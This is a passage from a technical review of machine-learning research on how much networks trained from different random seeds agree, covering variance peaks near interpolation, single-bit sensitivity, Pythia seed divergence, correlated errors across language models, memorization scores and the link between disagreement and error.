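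The same thing happens in larger networks. In one case, a network has p units whose activations are independent standard Gaussian draws on every input, and training adjusts only the outgoing weights to fit 100 training examples with targets of 1 or −1. The seed variance on a new input is then p/(99 − p) when p is below 99 and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101. The variance is about 0.11 with 10 units, 10 with 90, 11 with 110 and 0.11 again with 1,000.

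Variance can also peak when data are unlimited. Suppose the target is a linear function of 100 independent inputs and has a variance of 1. A linear network with p random, fixed hidden units can use only p random directions in the input space, so on average it captures p/100 of the target. The seed determines which part it captures.

| Hidden units | Squared shared bias | Seed variance | Excess error |
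|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training runs with 10 units disagree with each other as much as runs with 90 units do, although their error is nine times as large. With 10 units, most of the error is common to every run because every run misses most of the target. The peak in disagreement at 50 units agrees with the analysis in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020), which places the peak at about half the number of input dimensions.

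Yang and colleagues also found a peak in variance in real networks. They split CIFAR-10 into halves, trained a ResNet-34 on each half and repeated this for three random splits, using widths from one-eighth to four times the standard value. As width increased, the bias fell steadily, while the variance rose and then fell. The networks were trained on different images as well as with different seeds, so the measured variance includes sampling variance. The pattern also appeared with other architectures, datasets and losses.

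The rise and fall in variance helps explain double descent, where test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow. Test error depends on both bias and variance, so it can fall steadily even while disagreement between training runs is rising. This happened in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, where bias was much larger than variance. Adding wrong labels to the training set made the peak in variance large enough to produce double descent. When Yang and colleagues trained with log loss on only 10,000 images, variance dominated, and test loss rose before it fell.

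*Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) shows the peak by plotting decision boundaries, the places in input space where a classifier's label changes. Repeated runs of one architecture generally gave similar boundaries, while changing the architecture changed them visibly. Very narrow and very wide networks both had reproducible boundaries, but near the interpolation threshold the boundaries broke into many small regions that did not recur from run to run. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) also links an early hump in some of its variance curves to this threshold.

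The peak could also explain an apparently contrary result. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, trained pairs of very small networks on one pass through 2²⁶ synthetic examples. A simple rule generated most of the examples by passing a weighted sum of 32 binary features through a fixed curve to give a probability. A model with no hidden units could match this rule exactly, and its runs disagreed least. Going from one hidden unit to two could improve accuracy but also increased disagreement, and larger networks disagreed more still. In such small networks, each added unit may give training more places to end up without making any of them reliably reachable. This trend shouldn't be extended to networks with thousands of units per layer, but it shows that large amounts of data don't guarantee agreement.

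Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, found the opposite trend among standard image classifiers. They trained each architecture with ten seeds and compared the labels the runs assigned to synthetic images made to resemble the training data. WideResNet-28 was more accurate than ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and its runs disagreed less. Disagreement also fell with more training examples. However, the three architectures also differ in depth and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

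### Initialization, data order and a single bit

Researchers disagree about which source of randomness matters most. The table compares the CIFAR-10 experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, described earlier, with a similar one by Summers and Dinneen. Each row shows the share of test images that received different labels when only the named source differed between runs.

| Source of difference | Bhojanapalli and colleagues (ResNet-32) | Summers and Dinneen (ResNet-14) |
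|---|---|---|
| All sources | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Initialization | 7.9% | 10.7% |
| Data order | 5.7% (including augmentation) | 10.6% |
| Hardware or low-level software | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| One bit of one weight | Not tested | 10.6% |

In the experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, initialization had the largest effect and hardware noise the smallest, but Summers and Dinneen found almost no difference between the sources of randomness. Changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows caused as much disagreement as choosing new initial weights. In a small language model, disagreement was 17.3% with new initial weights and 17.7% with a one-bit change.

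In one example, the one-bit change was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. After one pass through the training data, the changed and unchanged networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. After three passes, one was 41% accurate and the other 31%. A difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ must double about 31 times to reach 1, and three passes took about 290 training steps, so differences were doubling roughly every ten steps. Two runs that start from completely different weights therefore diverge only a few hundred steps sooner than two that start one bit apart, in a training run of almost 49,000 steps.

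Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes before introducing randomness, and the final accuracies still varied nearly as much as before, so the early steps weren't uniquely important.

The results of the two experiments most likely differ because training amplifies small differences more strongly in some setups than in others. If the amplification is strong enough, any disturbance eventually has its full effect, whatever its source, but if it is weaker, a rounding error grows only partway and the initial weights have a lasting effect. Summers and Dinneen's other results fit this account. In a linear classifier, a one-bit change altered no test predictions. In a small network on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, it changed 0.30% of predicted labels, compared with 0.56% when every source varied. The two CIFAR-10 experiments used different architectures and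 learning-rate schedules, so they can't show which of these controls the amplification.

The effects of the different sources of randomness also aren't additive. In the experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, initialization alone caused 7.9% disagreement and data order alone caused 5.7%, but all sources together caused only 8.0%. It therefore makes little sense to attribute a percentage of the disagreement to initialization.

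Data order can make training runs produce different models even without this kind of instability. When Snapp and Shamir shuffled examples over long stretches of their data, even the models with no hidden units made substantially different predictions. Such a model has a single optimum, but the runs approached it from different directions and training ended before they reached it.

Extreme sensitivity to a single bit is compatible with the theory that very wide networks learn the same function, because two runs can end with very different weights and still compute similar functions. Instability makes the runs separate, but it doesn't determine how much their outputs end up differing. Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change caused about as much disagreement as all sources of randomness combined in each of three ResNets, but the disagreement fell sharply as the networks got larger.

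| Network on CIFAR-10 | Labels that differ, all sources | Labels that differ, one-bit change | Rank correlation of logits, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 20.1% | 19.8% | 0.924 |
| 14 layers | 10.7% | 10.6% | 0.871 |
| 18 layers | 4.8% | 4.7% | 0.808 |

The last column measures how similarly two runs rank all their logits across test images and classes. This similarity fell even though the runs agreed on more labels. One possible reason is that an accurate network puts the correct class far ahead of the others, so the order of the remaining classes barely affects the loss and can vary freely between runs. Whether larger networks agree more can therefore depend on which part of the output a researcher compares.

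### Loss curves that match across sizes

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) compared the loss curves of transformers of several sizes trained on CIFAR-5M. Each model trained for close to the compute-optimal time for its size. The study subtracted an estimate of the irreducible loss from each curve, then rescaled the result so that final loss and total compute were both 1. The rescaled curves almost coincided. When the learning rate decayed, the differences between sizes were smaller for much of training than the differences between seeds of a single size.

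*Abra* (2026) found the same pattern in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It repeated training with different seeds for models with 60 million, 120 million and 250 million parameters. After the first 15% of training, the rescaled curves varied no more between model sizes than between seeds.

These results show that models of different sizes progress similarly, but they provide little evidence about whether the models learn the same function. Rescaling makes the curves meet at the end by construction and removes the difference in loss between small and large models. Even identical losses wouldn't imply identical predictions. For example, the two models of a fair coin discussed earlier had the same expected loss but favored opposite outcomes.

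## Whether larger language models agree more across seeds

Language models with matching loss curves may still make different predictions, so Fehlauer and colleagues compared the predictions directly. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and measured the average KL divergence between seeds on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They repeated this at checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) throughout training. By the end, larger models agreed more closely across seeds than smaller ones did, but agreement had not risen steadily during training.

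### Four phases of training

| Phase | Training steps | What the models predict | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Nearly the same probability for every token | Almost unchanged |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Each token in proportion to its overall frequency | Rises quickly |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that increasingly depend on the context | Falls quickly |
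| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onward | Tokens that depend on longer stretches of context | Rises slowly in the larger models |

A full Pythia run has 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, so the first three phases take up less than 2% of training. The models agree most at around step 256, when their predictions still depend little on the context. Every seed trains on data with almost the same token frequencies, so every seed learns almost the same frequencies.

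After step 2,000, larger models reconverge faster. The smallest ones hardly reconverge, and their seeds finish about as far apart as they were before training.

Reconvergence starts at about the same time as a jump in how much the models gain from distant context. Researchers link that jump to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also stabilize training, but the only evidence for this is that the two happen together. Around the same time, Pythia's learning rate, which climbs for the first 1,430 steps, starts to fall. That rise and fall could by itself make seeds diverge and then settle. The learning rate can't explain all the differences between sizes, though, because the three smallest models share one learning rate and still converge to different degrees.

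### How seeds can diverge while their losses fall

The loss of every Pythia model fell throughout training, including the phase when models trained from different seeds were growing less alike. Models can all get closer to a single target while moving apart, because they can approach it from different sides.

Suppose the next token is always A or B, and the context contains one of two equally common cues. A follows the first cue 90% of the time, and B follows the second cue 90% of the time. Two models trained from different seeds start by learning only that A and B are equally common overall. Then one model learns the first cue while the other learns the second, and later each learns the cue it is missing.

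| What the seeds have learned | Seed 1: probability of A after each cue | Seed 2: probability of A after each cue | Excess loss of each (bits) | KL divergence between them (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies only | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.53 | 0 |
| One cue each | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Both cues | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Learning one cue halves each seed's excess loss and raises the divergence between seeds from zero to its highest value. As an earlier section showed, low excess loss limits how much seeds can disagree, but seeds with high excess loss can still agree completely.

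A model with the capacity to learn only one cue would stay in the middle row, and the seed could determine which cue it learned. That may be why the smallest Pythia models never reconverge. Another possible reason is that small models deteriorate late in training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released the extra seeds, found that accuracy on multiple-choice tasks dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, and dropped most in the smallest models.

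### Agreement by type of word

The divergence varies widely between tokens, which the average doesn't show. Among the tokens that Fehlauer and colleagues list, it ranges from 0.01 just before "ptions", which the preceding letters nearly determine, to 2.87 just before "LEY".

Seeds agreed fairly well on frequent tokens, even during the sharp-divergence phase. On infrequent tokens they moved apart sharply in that phase and ended further apart than they began. By the end of training, seeds agreed much more closely on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Agreement on nouns was particularly poor, and in the 410-million-parameter models, seeds disagreed on singular, plural and proper nouns at least about as much at the end of training as at the start. Agreement was better on verbs, especially on simple forms such as the past tense.

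Function words are also frequent, so the effects of word class and frequency could be the same effect. To separate them, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a linear regression that included frequency, word class and model size, and it supported the same conclusions. Predictability had a limited effect. Seeds agreed closely on tokens that the trained models predicted very easily, but they agreed about equally on moderately and extremely surprising ones.

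Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a related pattern in Pythia models. As the models grew, disagreement fell more slowly on harder tokens, so those tokens made up a growing share of the remaining disagreement.

### How much weight the Pythia result can bear

The main weakness of the Pythia study is that it tests only small models. The largest of its five sizes has 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue in larger models.

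The text sample is also small. Neighboring tokens come from the same documents, so the 4,662 tokens provide less evidence than 4,662 independent ones would, and some word classes must have contributed very few. Kishino and colleagues used 10,000 passages, and a fresh sample of the same size gave divergences between checkpoints that correlated at 0.99 with the originals. The overall averages in the smaller study are probably sound, but the results for individual kinds of noun or verb are less certain.

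A third problem is that two of the runs are outliers. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and found only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. The loss of both had spiked during training. Kishino and colleagues found that these two runs diverged from the other seeds much more than the others did from one another, and left them out of their averages.

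Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so seed 3 appears in four of their ten pairs at the largest size. If ordinary pairs had a divergence of 0.1 and pairs with seed 3 had 0.2, the average would be 0.14. Seed 3, the outlier, probably made the largest models look less consistent than they usually are. Larger models still agreed more, so removing seed 3 would most likely strengthen that result.

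However, two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers that went wrong in this way, compared with none of the forty smaller runs. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but larger size could make typical runs agree more while also making an occasional bad run more likely.

### Evidence from other groups of seeds

PolyPythias has ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and each seed changes both the initial weights and the way documents are packed into batches. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the seeds' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of answers by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

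Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak probably came from models all choosing the same wrong default answer. The lack of clear reconvergence afterward is a reason for caution about the KL result. But kappa compares only the chosen answers, and on several of the tests models of every size did no better than chance, so the seeds had little knowledge to agree on. On BLiMP, a test of whether models can identify which of two sentences is grammatical, Fehlauer and colleagues used the models' probabilities and saw roughly the same phases as before.

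They also checked MultiBERTs, a set of 25 training runs of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The seeds again diverged and then slowly reconverged. The released checkpoints skip the first 20,000 steps, so the earliest phases are missing. All the models are the same size, so they can't be used to test whether size affects agreement between seeds.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran the widest test of size, which covered Pythia, two newer families called DataDecide and Delphi, and their own small models that predict text one character at a time. Their measure of disagreement, the spread, fell slowly with size in every family. Given the fitted exponents, halving the spread takes 32 times as many parameters for Delphi and about 4,700 times as many for the character models. In the character models, extra training data hardly changed the spread once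 a model had been trained on about 25 bytes of text per parameter.

These results support the claim that larger language models agree more across seeds, but they also suggest that getting agreement through size alone takes a lot of compute.

The same researchers tested when the disagreement arises by continuing to train several copies of a partly trained character model, each with the remaining data in a different order. Their fitted formula implies that sharing the first 2.5% of training removes about 17% of the eventual spread, and sharing the first half removes about 63%. This outsized effect of early training fits the sharp divergence near the start of the Pythia runs.

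Experiments with larger models don't test the effect of size. *PolyPythias* describes ten unreleased training runs of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight seeds of 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between the seeds, even with the same data order, but loss-based measures were fairly stable.

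Similar loss across seeds is weak evidence that models agree. For a 50-million-parameter model, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) estimates that loss varies across seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.0027. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.008 for their 300-million-parameter models, but the gain from pooling two of those models, described earlier, was roughly 16 times that. The models made substantially different predictions even though they were almost equally good. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order varied the loss nearly as much as changing both, as in some of the image experiments.

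### Shared mistakes across developers

Comparisons between models from different developers can cover much larger sizes, but they are weaker evidence because overlapping data and copied methods could also explain any agreement.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models' answers matched on questions both got wrong, to exclude agreement that comes from both being right.

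| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Expected match if wrong answers were random | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. In a regression that also accounted for whether two models came from the same company, the predicted match rate on HELM was 13.5 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy than when both were average. On Hugging Face the difference was 5 points, less than the 7.6 points associated with sharing a base architecture. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, more accurate models again had more similar errors.

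Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They first calculated how often two models would agree if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. They then corrected for the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

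One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause of the trend.

This measure has the drawback of depending on confidence. Suppose two identical models each give 70% to one of four options and 10% to each of the others, and their top option is correct 70% of the time. Their similarity is only 0.26. If both instead give 100% to the same top options, their similarity rises to 1, although their answers haven't changed. More capable models could therefore score higher partly because they are more confident. Confidence probably isn't the whole explanation, since Goel and colleagues found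 consistent trends with other measures.

Random guessing is also a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because test writers choose wrong options to be tempting, and some are more tempting than others. Errors in the answer key could also make more accurate models appear to agree more when they are wrong. Suppose a test has 50 questions with the wrong answer marked as correct, and two models both give the true answer to all of them. These count as 50 matching mistakes. Both models also make real mistakes on some other questions, where their answers match a third of the time. Their overall match rate is 41% if there are 400 of these other questions and 67% if there are 50, although their real mistakes are equally similar in both cases.

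### Why shared mistakes don't show a common optimum

If two models give the same wrong answer, neither has reached the optimum for answering questions correctly. Their agreement must have another cause, and shared training data is an obvious candidate. A misconception common on the web will appear in most developers' datasets. A base model that repeats it may even be predicting web text well, so models could be approaching the optimum for predicting text while sharing an error about the world.

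In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained small models with three architectures on the same text and found that they agreed early in training. From step 80 onward, the log probabilities that the models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or higher across both seeds and architectures, though none of the models could have been near the optimum at step 80. Across all the models in the study, word frequency, the frequency of short word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in log probabilities. Models that learn such statistics from the same text will make similar predictions.

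Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can also pass on mistakes. Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer partly for this reason, but a developer can also train on a competitor's outputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two models, but independently trained models seem unlikely to match so closely.

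Shared benchmarks can also make models more similar. Developers who tune their models on the same tests may adopt the same training methods, and test questions can leak into the training data along with any errors in their answer keys. The most accurate models may have been tuned this way the most, so accuracy and similarity could rise together without either causing the other.

Shared mistakes are evidence of shared bias. A majority vote usually helps when models make different mistakes, but it does not correct a mistake that most of them share.

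Comparisons within Pythia also point to shared bias, and they avoid the complication of different developers. Kishino and colleagues found a divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte between seeds, but larger divergences between models of different sizes. The divergence was 0.28 between the original 410-million-parameter model and the 1-billion-parameter model, and 1.7 between the same small model and the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The small models are much closer to one another than to a larger model trained on the same data, so most of what separates them from it is common to all the seeds.

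## Disagreement that remains on atypical and memorized examples

Networks trained from different seeds agree more on some inputs than on others. In the Pythia models, for example, they disagreed most on rare tokens. An unusual input may resemble only one or two training examples, so a network's prediction depends heavily on what it learned from them.

### The memorization score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score for how much a network's answer on a training example depends on having trained on that example:

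memorization score = P(network gives the example's label, trained with it) − P(network gives that label, trained without it)

The probabilities are over training runs with different seeds. Suppose 98% of runs label a photograph of an unusual bird correctly when it is in the training set, but only 8% do when it isn't. Its score is the difference, 0.90. If 97% of runs would label an ordinary photograph correctly without training on it, its score can't exceed 0.03. Mislabeled photographs tend to have high scores, because a network trained only on the rest of the data is unlikely to predict the wrong label they were given.

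The average score over a training set equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. If a network is 100% accurate on its training images and 76% accurate on new ones, the average score is about 0.24.

Measuring the score directly would mean retraining many times without each example, which takes millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used a method that needs far fewer runs. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so they could use the same runs to estimate every example's score. With 2,000 runs on ImageNet, they estimated that about 32% of the training images had scores of at least 0.3. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual examples, outliers and mislabeled ones.

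### Why rare examples have to be memorized

In Feldman's explanation, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as one species of bird seen from one angle. A few subpopulations are common, but a long tail of rare ones makes up a large share of the data. He assumes that a learner often can't predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen an example from that subpopulation.

In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some have a frequency of around 1/n, so they are likely to matter on new data, while others are so rare that they will hardly ever appear again. One example isn't enough to tell which kind a subpopulation is, so a learner has to memorize examples of both kinds to do well on the more frequent kind.

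Feldman proved a lower bound on the cost of not doing so:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of single examples not fitted

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, a learner that fits none of these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error of 15%.

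The remaining 15% error could produce a lot of disagreement between seeds or none. In the training set, 17% of examples are the only one from their subpopulation. By a standard result in statistics, about the same share of new examples will come from subpopulations the learner has never seen. It can only guess their labels, and with ten classes it is wrong nine times out of ten. If each seed guesses independently, two runs disagree on about 15% of all inputs. If the architecture leads every seed to make the same guess, the runs never disagree, but the error is still 15%.

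Feldman and Zhang's experiments support the theory, though not conclusively. Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with high memorization scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* cautions that it's unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

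### Agreement on a memorized example and on similar inputs

Seeds can agree on a memorized training example and still disagree on new inputs that resemble it.

A high memorization score implies agreement on the training example. If the score is 0.9, at least 90% of runs give the example's label, so in at least 81% of pairs of independent runs, both runs give it. Networks large enough to fit the whole training set agree on every training example, including the mislabeled ones. This agreement comes from the shared training labels, so it would occur even if the networks differed on every other input.

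Feldman and Zhang measured influence, or how much including a particular training example raises the chance that a model classifies a test example correctly. On ImageNet, they found 1,641 pairs in which a training image with a memorization score of at least 0.25 had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an influence that large. The two images in a pair usually looked alike.

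Runs can still disagree often with an influence of this size. Suppose training on the unusual bird raises the share of runs that recognize a similar bird from 30% to 55%. Nearly every run gets the training photograph right, but in about half of all pairs of runs, only one gets the new photograph right. Whether a run recognizes the new bird depends on how closely it associates the two photographs, which can vary with the seed.

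Some memorized examples have no noticeable influence on any test example. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, notes that useless or mislabeled examples can have memorization scores as high as useful ones. Other memorized examples might affect inputs that don't closely resemble them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can help a network handle new combinations of features.

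Which examples networks memorize seems to depend largely on the data. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found that different architectures memorized strongly correlated sets of examples. When they retrained only the last layer, on top of a representation from a network trained on all the data, they completely failed to detect memorized examples, which suggests that most memorization happens in earlier layers. Two networks could therefore memorize the same example and still represent it differently.

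### Stable accuracy with unstable predictions

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) measured, on a much larger scale, how predictions vary between runs. He trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. With 64 passes through the data, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.15 percentage points.

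Jordan found that each test image had its own probability of being classified correctly in a training run, and that errors on different images were almost independent. For example, one image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If these results were independent, both images would be classified correctly in 22.0% of runs, and the measured figure was 21.8%.

If a run's errors on different images are independent, its number of errors has variance Σεᵢ(1 − εᵢ), where εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. For the 10,000 test images, this predicts a standard deviation of 14.5 errors, close to the measured 14.9.

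The same sum, which is 14.5 squared or about 210, also determines how often two runs differ. The chance that exactly one of them gets image i wrong is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), so they differ in correctness on about 420 images, or 4.2% of the test set. Their total numbers of errors typically differ by only about 20, because each run gets about half of those 420 images wrong.

On a larger test set, these differences would cancel even more closely. Jordan estimated that accuracy on the underlying distribution had a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points across runs. When he split the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points more accurate than average on the other. Choosing the best-scoring of many seeds therefore barely improves accuracy, though it changes which images the classifier gets wrong.

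This pattern depends on reliable training. After only four passes, accuracy on the underlying distribution varied by 0.52 points. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. He estimated a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. The larger model's runs differed substantially in quality, so greater size didn't make training more consistent here.

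Jordan's experiments also show that networks with the same accuracy can make different kinds of error. Removing data augmentation and removing 80% of the training images each lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 87.5%. A large ensemble reached 91.2% without augmentation but only 89.8% with fewer images. So the runs trained on fewer images shared more of their error, as you would expect if whole kinds of image were missing from the training set.

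### Why disagreement is often close to the error rate

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that on ImageNet and iNaturalist, two runs disagreed much less often than each was wrong. The disagreement and error rates were nearly equal on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, with both at about 27% on CIFAR-100.

*Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) reported this near-equality for networks trained on separate samples of data. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that it almost held even when both networks trained on the same data. The following results are for a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

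| What differs between the two runs | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Using the same training images lowered disagreement by only about 12%. In the wide, shallow networks of Neal and colleagues, by contrast, the training sample accounted for most of the variance. The two experiments used different architectures and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other.

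Jiang and colleagues explain the near-equality through calibration across seeds. The runs are calibrated as a group if, among all the images that a share p of runs label "cat" and the rest label "dog", a share p are cats.

Two runs disagree when one answers "cat" and the other "dog", which has probability:

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

A run is wrong when it answers "cat" for a dog or "dog" for a cat. Since a share p of the images are cats, this has probability:

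p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The two are equal at every value of p, so their averages over all images are also equal. With more than two classes, both equal one minus the sum of the squared shares.

For example, if 70% of runs answer "cat", disagreement is 42%. The average error is also 42% if 70% of the images are cats. But if all of them are cats, the error is 30%, and if half are, it is 50%.

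The equality between error and disagreement doesn't hold for individual images. If nearly every run gives an image the same wrong label, error on that image is close to 100% and disagreement is close to zero. Jiang and colleagues note that a significant fraction of images have more disagreement than error, and another fraction have more error than disagreement. These differences roughly cancel in the average.

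Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that this explanation is less informative than it seems. They show that the equality follows almost immediately from this strong form of calibration, and that it also holds for a single calibrated model if its answers are sampled from its own probabilities. The result therefore doesn't explain why separately trained networks should be calibrated as a group.

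They also object to using disagreement to estimate error on unlabeled data, because checking the calibration requires labels. In their experiments, calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and a reliable estimate would be most useful when disagreement is high. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels, but think calibration may be a reasonable assumption when the new data come from the training distribution.

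### When disagreement vanishes but errors remain

The near-equality between disagreement and error can't hold for an infinitely wide network that learns a deterministic but imperfect function. Every seed gives the same label to each input, so disagreement is zero while the error rate isn't. Calibration also fails, because it requires that a label chosen by every run always be correct.

Jiang and colleagues proved that their measure of calibration error is at least as large as the gap between the error rate and disagreement. If all runs converge to the same network, disagreement is zero, so a network that is wrong on 5% of inputs must have a calibration error of at least 0.05. Linear classifiers already behave this way. Jordan points out that their training loss has a single optimum, so repeated runs converge to the same predictions, including the same mistakes.

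If wider networks approach such a limit, calibration across seeds should eventually get worse relative to the error rate. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) provides relevant measurements from 10,000 runs of each of these networks.

| Width | Training length | Error rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 6.75% | 0.031 |
| Standard | 2 times standard | 6.14% | 0.023 |
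| 1.5 times standard | 1.5 times standard | 5.68% | 0.027 |

The wider network had a lower error rate than the standard one trained for twice as long, but a higher calibration error. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the change in width was small and the training length also changed, so the comparison isn't a good test of the theory. Two runs of the wider network must still disagree on at least 3.0% of images, because disagreement can't differ from the error rate by more than the calibration error.

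Disagreement would also stop equaling error if the models all learned the best possible classifier. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) shows that disagreement between models trained on separate samples is related to excess error, not total error. If label noise makes even the best classifier wrong 15% of the time, models that all learn it never disagree but still have a 15% error rate.

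Nikolaou tested this on a synthetic task with that irreducible error. A nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, had 27% error and 30% disagreement. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had 15.4% error and only 1.4% disagreement. Both fitted almost all the noisy training labels, but the forest's averaging kept those labels from having much effect on its predictions for new inputs. Models can therefore memorize noise without disagreeing much on new inputs.

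This suggests one explanation for the ImageNet result, where disagreement was well below the error rate. If some labels are ambiguous or wrong, networks can agree on the most reasonable answer and still be marked wrong. But shared bias would also keep disagreement below the error rate, so the low disagreement isn't evidence that the networks are close to the Bayes-optimal predictor.

### Diffusion models that memorize different images

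The nearest-neighbor rule has no random seed, so it always learns the same function from a given training set, but a different training set can change its answers. Diffusion models can behave similarly. They learn to recover clean images from noisy copies, and they generate images by removing noise.

With squared error and Gaussian noise, the function with the lowest possible training loss has an exact formula:

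D(z) = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2s²)

Here z is the noisy image, the xᵢ are the training images and s is the standard deviation of the noise. When s is small, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image. A model that learned this function exactly would reproduce its training images.

Suppose each image is a single pixel whose brightness is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. One model trains on the values 0.2 and 0.8, and another on 0.4 and 0.6. Given a noisy value of 0.3 with s = 0.05, the first model returns 0.2 and the second returns 0.4, while the Bayes-optimal answer is 0.3. If each model instead trained on its own random sample of 1,000 values, both would return values close to 0.3, typically differing by about 0.004.

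Real diffusion models change similarly as the amount of training data grows. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) compared networks trained on separate sets of images. Networks trained on too few images memorized their own training sets, but those trained on enough images learned nearly the same function.

A small model can't store every training image, so it has to learn a smoother function, which may be similar for different samples of data. With the data fixed, a larger model can come closer to the formula above. Models trained on the same images with different seeds then agree more, while models trained on different images agree less.

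### Memorized passages in language models

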